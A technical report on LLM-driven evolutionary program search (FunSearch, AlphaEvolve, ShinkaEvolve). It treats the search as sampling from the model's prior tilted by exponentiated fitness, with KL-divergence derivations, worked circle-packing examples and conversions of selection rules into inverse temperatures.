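# Evolutionary search with language models as sampling from a pretrained prior tilted by fitness

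## What evolutionary search with a language model is, and the terms needed to analyse it

Evolutionary search with a language model is a method for finding computer programs, or other texts, that score well on an automatic test. A language model writes candidates, a test program scores each one, and the better candidates go into the model's prompt for the next round. Researchers use the method mostly on problems where checking an answer is far easier than finding one, such as packing circles into a square, scheduling jobs in a data centre or multiplying matrices with fewer operations. The method descends from genetic programming, which evolves programs by random variation and selection, and replaces the random variation with a language model.

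*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gives a definition that fits most current systems. An evolutionary coding agent has a task specification with an executable evaluator, a population or archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that write new versions, and a procedure that selects the programs used to produce later generations. The language model is the *proposer*. The *evaluator* tests each candidate x and returns a number R(x), the candidate's *fitness*.

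### The loop in two systems

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, is the historical example. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid with n dimensions and three values per dimension. They wrote a short greedy program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, and left only the function that assigns the priorities for the search to write. The search began with a function that gives every point the same priority.

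In each round, the system picks two earlier versions of the function from its archive, favouring high scores and, among versions with identical scores, short ones. It pastes them into a prompt in order of score, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and adds the header of a version 2. The language model writes the body. The evaluator then runs the whole program and returns the size of the set it builds. The system discards programs that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set, and adds the rest to the archive as possible parents. The archive is divided into "islands" that evolve independently. Every four hours the system empties the worse half of them and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island, to keep one early high-scoring program from taking over the archive too soon.

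FunSearch's published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. In eight dimensions, FunSearch produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs reached that size.

AlphaEvolve is the current representative example. Its white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), gives its loop in six lines of pseudocode: sample a parent and some "inspiration" programs from the database, build a prompt, have the model generate an edit, apply the edit to the parent, run the evaluator, and store the child with its results. FunSearch uses the same loop, but AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines, where FunSearch changed one function of ten or twenty, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its prompts can hold scores, program outputs, instructions and relevant literature. Its best-known result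 is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively. Google has offered the system to customers since December 2025, when *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced its release.

A candidate can be a program that searches for the object the user wants, rather than the object itself. In much of *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), each candidate is a small program of this kind. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its fitness is the quality of the best object it finds.

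### How a language model gives a probability to a program

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt c and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole program x with n tokens is the product of these:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as the program gets longer. If a program has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole program has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. If each token has probability 0.95 instead, the figure is about 3.5 in a hundred thousand, some 50,000 times larger. So a program that is only slightly more conventional at every step can be far more likely overall, while fitness scores rarely differ by such large factors.

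The *prior*, p0(x), is this distribution when the prompt contains only the task description, with no parent program and no feedback. The simplest search draws many programs from p0, scores them and keeps the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) did this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the AlphaEvolve type, on four of the nine. Their budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the count is rough. But when Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution in AlphaEvolve and gave the model the same initial program every time, results on their two test problems got clearly worse. Sampling without evolution can work, but how well seems to depend on the problem.

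The prior depends on both the model and the task description. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with two prompts, one full of expert hints (use circles of different sizes, place some at the corners, try a particular optimisation library) and one with hardly any. All three runs with the detailed hints reached the known bound, compared with one of three with the other prompt. Three runs per prompt is weak evidence, but the direction is expected, because the hints make good programs more likely before the evaluator has scored anything. The hints also stay in the prompt in every later round, so they affect how the model edits programs as well as how it starts.

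That second distribution is called the *mutation kernel*, Q(y|x), and it gives the probability that the proposer, shown candidate x, writes candidate y. This notation leaves out the rest of the prompt, which usually includes other programs, scores and error messages. *SMCEvolve* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore adds a term for the context and an index for the stage of the search. As the archive fills up, the context changes, and so does the kernel.

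An experiment by Pelleriti and colleagues illustrates such a kernel. They took 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score, and gave a model the exact prompt from each moment ten more times. In the median case, every replay ran and none reproduced the original program, but the replays reached a median of 0.76 of the original score. A breakthrough of this kind is one draw from a distribution of possible children, many of them decent, and the prompt determines that distribution much more than it determines the particular program.

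### What changes when mutation is no longer blind

In classical genetic programming, the mutation kernel is a short list of handwritten operations, such as changing a constant, swapping two branches of a formula, or replacing one instruction with another. The algorithm randomly chooses which operation to apply and where. These operations are blind to the program's purpose, so they work the same way whether it packs circles or sorts a list.

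A language model's edits depend on what the code appears to be for. Georgiev and colleagues describe them as syntactically aware changes that follow the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the model's advantage to its training on a vast amount of human code, from which it learned common patterns. They also point out that the model is biased toward code that resembles what people write, a bias that genetic programming lacks.

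Blind mutation also has a bias, because any list of operations makes some programs easy to reach and others hard. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that choosing a good list takes knowledge of the problem. But the designer chooses that bias and could in principle work out its effects from the list. A language model's bias comes from its training data, and nobody has written it down. Many commercial models' interfaces do not even expose the probabilities, so Jiang and colleagues had to approximate one step of their method.

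Searching over programs adds a further tilt. Several programs can build the same object, so an object's prior probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that produce it. This favours objects that many short, natural programs can produce. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that program space may act as a prior for simplicity and structure, and steer the search away from messy local optima. This effect would hold to some degree for any proposer that writes code, whatever its training.

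### Measuring the distance from the prior

Selection pulls the distribution of candidates away from p0. To say how far, one needs a measure of distance between distributions, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler). It is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first:

KL(p ‖ p0) = Σ p(x) ln [ p(x) / p0(x) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a model asked for a circle packing writes a program based on a regular grid 90% of the time and one based on numerical optimisation 10% of the time. After some rounds of selection the population is half and half. The divergence from the prior is then

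0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If the whole population moved to numerical optimisation, the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, because swapping the prior and the population changes the divergence in the half-and-half case from 0.51 to 0.37 nats. The divergence is infinite if the population contains anything to which the prior gives probability zero. It is larger for whole programs. Concentrating the population on the 200-token program above, which has a probability of 7 in ten billion, gives a divergence of about 21 nats.

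The *inverse temperature*, β, converts fitness, measured in whatever units the evaluator uses, into nats. When fitness reweights the prior, one extra unit of fitness multiplies a candidate's weight by e^β. At β = 0 fitness has no effect, and at β = 2 a one-unit advantage multiplies the weight by about 7.4. One nat of divergence is equivalent to 1/β units of fitness, so at β = 2 the move from 90/10 to 50/50 is equivalent to about 0.26 units. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, so if the designer multiplies every score by ten, β must be divided by ten to keep the same behaviour.

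The temperature here is often confused with a language model's sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens the choice of the next token and so changes p0 itself. The symbol β also causes confusion, because some papers use it for the weight on the divergence, which is the reciprocal of β as used here. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025), which combines evolutionary search with further training of the proposer, uses β in this other sense.

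### What is the search maximising?

The designer of such a search specifies precisely what counts as better only in the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists working code to start from as an input alongside the metrics, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, also describes a problem statement in ordinary language that goes into the prompt. The starting code and problem statement are meant to start the search in a sensible direction and are not considered part of the goal. But the output also depends on what the proposer tends to write, so it is not entirely clear what the search as a whole is maximising.

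On the usual reading, fitness determines what the search finds, and a better proposer only reaches the same optimum in fewer steps. In an overview diagram by Novikov and colleagues, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". Surina and colleagues formulate evolutionary search as maximising a fitness function over the programs a model generates. Some evidence fits this reading. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that their results were not very sensitive to the choice of model, provided it had been trained on enough code. On one inequality problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but still beat the best bound in the literature for a few dollars.

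On the other reading, the proposer is part of the objective. Jiang and colleagues formulate the search as a trade-off between expected fitness and KL divergence from the prior. The optimal distribution is the prior reweighted by exponentiated fitness. On this account, the search favours whichever of two equally fit programs the model is more likely to write, and it can favour a slightly less fit program if the model is sufficiently more likely to write it. Changing the model would therefore change the optimum. Some observations also point towards this reading. When Georgiev and colleagues worked on Nikodym sets, a harder problem, their cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. FunSearch repeatedly found symmetric solutions although such solutions are rare, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this partly to their brevity and partly to the model's tendency to write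 code that looks human-written.

This evidence is not conclusive. The cheap model might have reached those constructions with a much larger budget, in which case it was only slow. FunSearch's selection rule favours short programs, so the symmetry could come as much from the rule as from the model. If the proposer almost never writes a program, that program will be missing from the results of a finite run whether the search disfavours it or just hasn't reached it yet.

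The two readings differ on how the proposer's influence on the population should change during a run. If the proposer is a speed-up, its influence should fade with more rounds, but if it is part of the objective, its influence should level off at a strength set by β. The second reading requires an explanation of where the penalty comes from and what fixes its size, because neither FunSearch's selection rule nor AlphaEvolve's six-line loop computes a divergence or subtracts a penalty.

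## Writing down the objective as fitness minus divergence from the prior

A penalty for straying from the prior could affect a search even if no one computes it. We can see how by writing down the penalty, working out which distribution of programs would be best under it, and then looking for a procedure that produces the same distribution without computing the penalty.

Let p be any distribution over candidate programs, such as the population at some point in a run. The objective is

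J(p) = E_p[R] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p0)

The first term is the average fitness of a program drawn from p, and the second is the divergence of p from the prior, in units of fitness. Jiang and colleagues use this objective for program search. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, use it for a system that designs molecules, antibodies and training programs. Testing a candidate is expensive in their setting, so they replace fitness with an estimate of how useful the test would be.

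### Finding the best distribution

The probabilities in p must sum to one. The standard way to enforce this is to add a term with an unknown constant μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

Σ p(x) R(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p0(x)] − μ (Σ p(x) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

R(x) − (1/β) (ln[p(x)/p0(x)] + 1) − μ = 0

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

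ln p(x) = ln p0(x) + βR(x) − (1 + βμ)

The last bracket is the same for every program. After taking exponentials it becomes a constant factor, and since the probabilities sum to one, that factor must be 1/Z:

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(βR(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p0(x) exp(βR(x))

This is the *tilted distribution*: the prior, with each program's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its fitness.

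A zero derivative doesn't prove that p* is the best distribution, or the only one. For that, take the definition of p* and solve it for fitness, which gives βR(x) = ln p*(x) − ln p0(x) + ln Z. Put this into the objective and the two ln p0 terms cancel, leaving

J(p) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p*)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof along these lines. Z does not depend on p, so the first term is a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So p* is the unique maximiser, and any other distribution falls short of the maximum by its divergence from p*, divided by β. The original objective instead uses the divergence from p0. The proof requires Z to be finite, which it always is if fitness has an upper bound.

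Yu and colleagues identify this result as the Gibbs variational principle and cite a 1975 paper by Donsker and Varadhan.

### A worked example with three programs

Suppose that a model asked for a circle packing writes one of three programs. The *grid* program places circles in rows, the *optimiser* numerically improves a random arrangement, and the *hybrid* optimises an unusual lopsided layout. The numbers here are made up. At β = 10, the weights p0(x) exp(βR(x)) are 0.9 · e⁵ = 133.6 for the grid, 0.0999 · e⁷ = 109.6 for the optimiser and 0.0001 · e¹⁰ = 2.2 for the hybrid. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 245.3, gives the probabilities.

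| | Fitness | Prior (β = 0) | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.544 | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| Optimiser | 0.7 | 0.0999 | 0.447 | 0.637 | 0.109 |
| Hybrid | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.257 | 0.888 |
| Average fitness | | 0.520 | 0.594 | 0.756 | 0.966 |
| KL from prior (nats) | | 0 | 0.44 | 2.98 | 8.07 |

At β = 10, the objective for p* is ln(245.3)/10 = 0.550. A population that stays at the prior scores 0.520. A population of only hybrids has a perfect average fitness of 1.0, but it is 9.21 nats from the prior, so its objective is 1.0 − 9.21/10 = 0.079. At β = 30, the same population scores 0.693, just below the maximum of 0.697.

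p* approaches the prior as β approaches zero, and concentrates on the fittest program as β grows without limit. Even in this limit, programs tied for the highest fitness share the probability in proportion to their prior probabilities.

A program with zero prior probability stays at zero for every β, because zero times any factor is zero. Conversely, if the prior gives every option some probability, the optimum does too, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes. A language model that samples from its full next-token distribution gives almost any text some tiny probability. Exact zeros come mostly from hard limits, such as a maximum length or a sampling setting that cuts off unlikely tokens.

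### The exchange rate between probability and fitness

Dividing p*(x) by p*(y) removes Z:

p*(x)/p*(y) = [p0(x)/p0(y)] · exp(β[R(x) − R(y)])

If x is d nats less probable than y under the prior, the tilted distribution gives them equal probability when x has a fitness advantage of d/β. The hybrid is 999 times less probable than the optimiser under the prior, which is 6.9 nats. To be equally probable after tilting, it needs a fitness advantage of 0.69 at β = 10, 0.35 at β = 20 and 0.23 at β = 30. Its actual advantage is 0.3, so it becomes more probable than the optimiser near β = 23. The optimiser is 2.2 nats less probable than the grid under the prior and has a fitness advantage of 0.2, so the two are equally probable near β = 11, and the grid is still slightly more probable in the β = 10 column.

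The same exchange rate applies to groups of equally fit programs, using each group's total prior probability. If the hybrid existed in 1,000 equally likely versions that differed only in their variable names, each version would be 6.9 nats less probable than the group, but the group would compete as before. It therefore usually makes more sense to apply the rate to an algorithm or a design choice than to one exact string of code.

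### Maximising the objective as Bayesian inference

A Bayesian posterior is a prior multiplied by a likelihood, which measures how well each possibility fits the evidence, and then rescaled to sum to one. The tilted distribution has this form, with exp(βR(x)) as the likelihood. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the likelihood as the probability that a text is "optimal", a yes-or-no variable, and set the logarithm of that probability equal to the text's reward. The posterior is then the distribution of texts given that they are optimal.

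A probability can't exceed one, so this requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the highest fitness from every score ensures this and leaves p* unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. At β = 10, the probability of a yes is e⁻⁵ (0.7%) for the grid, e⁻³ (5%) for the optimiser, and 100% for the hybrid.

If a filter keeps each program the model writes with that probability, the programs it keeps follow p*. This is rejection sampling, which Korbak and colleagues list as the simplest way to sample from such a posterior. It changes no weights and computes no divergence, but it keeps only about one program in 90 at β = 10 and one in 8,900 at β = 30. A practical search needs a more efficient way to sample from p*.

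### The equivalence with KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Developers of chat models use the same objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Then they adjust the language model's weights to raise the average reward of its texts minus a penalty for KL divergence from the model they started with. Korbak and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the parameter used here, so their β of 0.1 corresponds to a value of 10 in this report.

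If p is the model in training and p0 is the original model, this is J(p). The ideal result of training is therefore p*, and by the identity above, training is an attempt to bring the model's distribution as close as possible to p*. Fitting an adjustable distribution to a posterior is called *variational inference*.

Korbak and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the objective is average reward alone, and the best distribution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, which they call *distribution collapse*. Better exploration or a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent this, because any probability given to another text lowers the average. In practice, models trained this way become less fluent and more repetitive, and the paper cites examples from translation, dialogue and code generation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level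 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the tendency to collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. A KL penalty only counteracts this tendency, so developers have to tune its size carefully.

Collapse is less clearly bad in program search. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer is useless, but someone who wants to pack circles needs only one program. Korbak and colleagues discuss a similar case, translation, where arguably only the best output matters. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor. I don't think either reply helps much here, since a reliable evaluator can check which program is best.

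The better reason to avoid collapse in program search is that it can happen too early. In the example, about 99% of batches of 100 programs sampled from the prior contain no hybrid. If the search then fills its population with copies of the optimiser, the model can reach the hybrid only by editing the optimiser. FunSearch's regular island restarts guard against this. So a penalty can be useful during the search even when closeness to the prior isn't part of the goal. It may also be worth having for its own sake if the evaluator misses something that matters, such as whether the code works outside the test cases.

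### Separating the target from the method of reaching it

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating *modelling*, which means choosing the target distribution, from *inference*, which means approximating it. The target does not have to involve an exponential. For example, a designer can enforce a strict rule by setting the probability of every forbidden text to zero and keeping the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Evolutionary systems do this when they discard programs that crash.

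The two problems need different fixes. Suppose a search keeps returning the grid program. If the selection rule corresponds to β = 10, sampling from p* would give roughly the same result, so a better sampler won't change it, and the designer has to raise β or change the prompt. If the rule corresponds to β = 30, the population is still far from p*, and more computing time might help.

Most searches, however, report the best program they found rather than a random member of the final population. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, points out that the average quality of the tilted distribution does not limit how good that best program can be. In the example, getting one hybrid takes on average 10,000 independent draws from the prior, but 111 draws from p* at β = 10 and about four at β = 20. The prior therefore affects the reported result mainly by changing how long the search takes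 to find it. This partly reconciles the two readings of the proposer's role, because the prior can permanently shape the population and still only delay the discovery of the best program.

### How evolution differs from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights until the model itself approximates p*, and the developer sets the size of the penalty as a number in the training code. Evolutionary search normally leaves the weights frozen (Surina and colleagues' system is an exception) and approximates p* with a collection of programs. The collection can include any program but is limited in size, whereas a network may be unable to represent p* with any setting of its weights.

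In reinforcement learning, the penalty makes the effective reward of a text R(x) − (1/β) ln[p(x)/p0(x)], which falls as the model writes that text more often. Korbak (2024) notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this is not a standard reward, because it changes whenever the model's weights change. At p* the effective reward is the same for every text. In the example at β = 10, it is 0.550 for all three programs, so moving probability from one to another gains nothing. An evolutionary evaluator, by contrast, gives a program the same score however many copies are in the archive, so the scores alone don't prevent one program from filling it.

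*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's weights frozen but still sets the strength of the penalty explicitly. The method runs several parallel attempts at a task, such as shopping on a simulated website. At intervals, it uses a small trained model to predict future reward, then drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones. It beat prompting alone in three test environments. With enough parallel attempts, it also beat a common reinforcement learning method that changes the weights. This is evidence that sampling can substitute for training in practice, though it doesn't show that either method came close to p*.

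### Where a penalty comes from when nobody sets one

A simple step in Yu and colleagues' system shows how selection can create a penalty for diverging from the prior. The language model writes a pool of N candidates, and the system picks one at random with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The prior enters through the pool, where candidates that the model writes more often appear more often. The selection rule itself includes neither the prior nor a divergence term.

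A pool of 10,000 programs that matches the prior exactly contains 9,000 grids, 999 optimisers and one hybrid. At β = 10, each grid has weight e⁵, each optimiser e⁷ and the hybrid e¹⁰. The chances of picking a grid, an optimiser or the hybrid are then 0.544, 0.447 and 0.009, the same as under p*. So selecting by fitness alone from programs that the model wrote gives approximately the distribution that maximises fitness minus divergence, and the approximation improves as the pool grows.

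When the pool is small, selection stays closer to the prior than p* does at large β. Only about 1% of pools of 100 contain a hybrid, so this procedure can't pick one more than about 1% of the time, even at β = 30, where p* gives it a probability of 89%. More generally, choosing from a pool of N can multiply a candidate's probability by at most N, so it can't move the distribution more than ln N nats from the prior. This limit is 4.6 nats for a pool of 100, while p* at β = 30 is 8.07 nats from the prior.

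This explains a single round of selection. In later rounds the model edits existing programs, so new candidates come from the mutation kernel instead of p0, and the population may approach a tilted version of a different distribution.

### Is "inference" only a new name for optimisation?

A sceptic could accept all of this algebra and still say that the search is optimisation, because J(p) is a quantity to maximise, and that the Bayesian terms add nothing. Korbak and colleagues make the opposite complaint, calling reinforcement learning a "redescription" of divergence minimisation. They argue that reinforcement learning without the KL term leads to collapse, while methods that minimise a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well, and they conclude that the divergence is responsible for the success. But their evidence concerns fluent and varied text, and it gives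 little reason to prefer one vocabulary over the other for program search.

The objection also has a technical version. Any distribution p that avoids programs with zero prior probability is p0 tilted by the fitness function (1/β) ln[p(x)/p0(x)], so describing a population as tilted after the fact adds no information. The designer can also choose β freely, whereas in ordinary Bayesian statistics the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose.

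The claim becomes informative if one fixes p0, R and β in advance. The log-odds between any two programs must then differ from their prior log-odds by β times the difference in fitness, with the same β for every pair. In the example, β = 20 gives a shift of 4 nats for the optimiser against the grid and 10 nats for the hybrid against the grid. If someone measured shifts of 4 and 6 nats, no value of β would fit both. Programs with equal fitness must also keep their prior odds. If the model writes one of them nine times as often as the other, the first should remain nine times as common in the population however long the search runs. The weaker claim that the search finds fitter programs implies neither constraint.

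The theory also predicts how much average fitness should rise for a given divergence from the prior. If fitness under the prior is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting by β raises the average by βσ² and produces a divergence of β²σ²/2 nats. The gain is therefore σ times the square root of twice the divergence. Korbak and colleagues note that reward in one set of training experiments rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, which they say the Bayesian view had yet to explain. The normal case produces that pattern, but real rewards may not be normally distributed, and a partly trained model may not be a tilted version of the original.

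Li tested whether the tilt predicts the level a search reaches. In most of Li's experiments, a language model rewrites a program for online bin packing, the task of putting items into as few bins as possible as they arrive. The search compares parent and child on a random sample of test instances and keeps the winner. A smaller sample makes the comparison noisier, which corresponds to a lower β, and Li derives an approximate formula for β in terms of the sample size. To estimate the distribution that selection tilts, Li had the model make 100 successive changes, accepting every working program. Li repeated this 24 times and used the second half of each sequence. Li recorded the predictions before starting the searches.

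Quality rose with the sample size in six of seven settings, but any theory of noisy selection predicts that, and Li treats it only as a sanity check. On bin packing, the search achieved only 62–88% of the predicted gain when the model edited the parent, but 109–119% when it was instructed to write new heuristics. The search also exceeded the prediction in a further test on prompt optimisation.

Some of the shortfall may come from runs that were too short. With one model and a neutral instruction, runs from a weak program ended below the prediction, while runs from a strong one ended at or slightly above it, as expected if both were slowly approaching the same level. Short runs can't explain the results for small edits, where runs from a strong program fell below the predicted level. In one setting, quality dropped from 0.9559 to 0.9509, when the prediction was 0.9548.

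Runs from different starting programs never reached a common level within Li's budget, so it is unknown whether repeated editing and selection lead to a tilted distribution at all. The error could come from the target, if the estimate of β or of the unselected distribution is wrong, or from the sampler. Li's derivation assumes that without selection, changes from x to y are as frequent in the long run as changes from y to x, and Li acknowledges that language models do not generally satisfy this assumption.

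## Converting a selection rule into an inverse temperature

The tilted distribution gives definite predictions only once the inverse temperature β has a value, but most evolutionary systems use a selection rule instead of setting β. For example, they may keep the best tenth of the population or choose parents by rank. Some rules correspond to a single inverse temperature, while others correspond to a different one for every pair of programs. Mutation then changes how much of the tilt remains from round to round.

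### Selection without mutation

Suppose each round replaces the population with copies of its members, in proportion to exp(Δβ·R), and nothing mutates. If p(x) is the share of program x before the round, its share afterwards is

p_next(x) = p(x) exp(Δβ·R(x)) / Σ p(y) exp(Δβ·R(y))

This is a case of the *replicator equation*, a standard biological model of selection in a large population. The equation multiplies each type's share by its average number of offspring and divides by the population average. Biologists call this number "fitness", but I use that word for the evaluator's score, so I'll call the number the *growth factor*, which here is w = exp(Δβ·R).

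Bayes' rule has the same form, as Harper (*The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, 2009) and Shalizi (*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, 2009) independently pointed out. The shares before the round are the prior, the growth factors are the likelihoods, and the shares afterwards are the posterior.

The growth factors from successive rounds multiply, so the increments in β add. If the population starts at the prior p0, three rounds at Δβ = 10 take it to the tilted distribution at β = 30. In the circle-packing example, the hybrid's share rises from 0.01% to 0.9% after the first round, 26% after the second, and 89% after the third.

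The equivalence has limits. Harper notes that the replicator equation is the more general of the two, because a type's growth factor can depend on the rest of the population and a likelihood can't. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) adds that the analogy holds only for infinite populations without mutation. In a small population, a type that selection favours can die out by chance. One hybrid competing with 99 optimisers at Δβ = 1 has an expected 1.3 copies in the next round, but about a one in four chance of leaving none.

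### Reading Δβ off a rule

To convert a rule, take two programs, find the ratio of their chances of selection, and divide its logarithm by the difference in fitness:

Δβ(x, y) = ln[s(x)/s(y)] / [R(x) − R(y)]

For two candidates x and y with different fitness, a selection rule implies the inverse temperature β = [log s(x) − log s(y)] / [f(x) − f(y)], where f is fitness and s(x) is the chance that the rule picks a particular copy of x. If β is the same for every such pair, the rule is an exact exponential tilt.

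FunSearch's selection rule is close to an exponential tilt by fitness. Romera-Paredes and colleagues choose parents with a *softmax*, meaning the probability is proportional to exp(score/T), so Δβ is 1/T. The temperature T starts at T0, falls linearly towards zero as an island gains programs, and returns to T0 after every N programs. Δβ is 2/T0 halfway through each cycle and 10/T0 nine-tenths of the way through.

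However, the softmax chooses between clusters of programs, not individual programs. A cluster contains all the programs on an island whose scores match on every test input, and it counts once however many programs it holds. This removes much of the prior's effect. In the earlier pool of 10,000 programs, a softmax over individual programs at Δβ = 10 picks the single hybrid 0.9% of the time. If each type forms one cluster, the same softmax picks the hybrid 95% of the time. The prior still affects which clusters exist, but its odds no longer affect the choice of parents among them. FunSearch then uses another softmax to favor short programs within the chosen cluster.

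*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes two other rules. One ranks the programs and gives rank r a weight of r^−α. At α = 1, the best program is twice as likely to be a parent as the runner-up, whether it leads by 0.3 or by 0.001. The implied Δβ is ln 2/0.3 = 2.3 for the larger lead and 693 for the smaller, and it rises as the scores in a population converge. The rule does approximate an exponential tilt if the number of programs above a given score falls exponentially with that score.

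The other rule multiplies two factors. The first is an S-shaped function of fitness, 1/(1 + exp(−λ(R − median))). Its implied Δβ is close to λ well below the median, λ/2 at the median and close to zero far above it, so the rule separates bad programs from middling ones much more sharply than good ones from the best. The second factor is 1/(1 + number of offspring), which halves a program's weight after its first child. No fixed fitness function can reproduce this factor, because it depends on the history of the search.

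### Truncation and best-of-n

Many evolutionary algorithms keep the top fraction of the population and discard the rest. This conditions the distribution on R ≥ c, where c is the score of the worst survivor. Every surviving program's probability is divided by the same number, P0(R ≥ c), so the divergence from the prior is

KL = −ln P0(R ≥ c)

Keeping the top half of a population gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original population, and keeping the top tenth gives 2.30. But truncation has no single temperature, because the implied Δβ is infinite between a survivor and a discarded program and zero between two survivors.

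Best-of-n draws n candidates and keeps the fittest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that its divergence from the prior is at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which researchers had often treated as the exact value. The formula is accurate when every candidate is so improbable that the n draws rarely include duplicates. But if a model writes a good answer half the time and a bad one half the time, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n is.

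They also give the exact distribution when no two candidates have the same fitness. The probability of keeping x is F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the prior probability of drawing a candidate no better than x and F⁻(x) is that of drawing a strictly worse one. In the circle-packing example with n = 100, this gives the optimiser 99.0%, the hybrid 1.0% and the grid 0.003%. The divergence is 2.3 nats, below the bound of 3.6 nats.

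The table compares the Δβ that each rule implies for two pairs of programs. The two ShinkaEvolve rows assume an archive with one program of each type and leave out the offspring factor.

| Rule | Optimiser vs grid | Hybrid vs optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Δβ = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rank weights, α = 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| S-shaped weights, λ = 10 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Keep R ≥ 0.7 | infinite | 0 |
| Best of 100 | 64 | 7.7 |

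For rules other than the softmax, one can define an effective Δβ as the tilt that gives the same average fitness. If fitness is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, truncation to the top tenth raises the average by 1.75σ, so its effective Δβ is 1.75/σ. Truncation produces a divergence of 2.30 nats, compared with 1.54 for the tilt. An exponential tilt achieves a given average fitness with the least possible divergence because it maximises average fitness minus a multiple of the divergence. Best-of-100 has less excess divergence than truncation. It raises the average by 2.51σ with a divergence of 3.62 nats, compared with 3.14 for the equivalent tilt.

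The effective inverse temperatures also don't add up over rounds. Keeping the top half raises the average by 0.80σ after one round and by 1.65σ after three, when only the top eighth remains, so tripling the rounds only roughly doubles the gain.

Even softmax selection is an exact tilt of the prior only when the pool is infinitely large. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the divergence of p* from the distribution of the chosen candidate is at most ln(1 + v/n), where n is the pool size and v is the variance of exp(βR) under the prior divided by the square of its mean. In the example, v is about 2 at β = 10, so the divergence for a pool of 100 is at most about 0.02 nats. At β = 30, v is about 7,900, and the bound for the same pool is 4.4 nats.

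I think Jiang and colleagues oversimplify when they describe AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as special cases of their own method with a fixed inverse temperature β. Neither of the ShinkaEvolve rules above is a softmax of fitness. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, a parent's weight depends on the *change* in β since the last round, so a fixed β would mean choosing parents uniformly. A softmax of constant sharpness adds the same Δβ in every round, and without mutation the total β grows without limit.

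### Adding mutation

In a real search, the selected programs go to the proposer, which edits them. If the children replace the population, the update becomes

p_next(x) ∝ Σ_y Q(x|y) exp(Δβ·R(y)) p(y)

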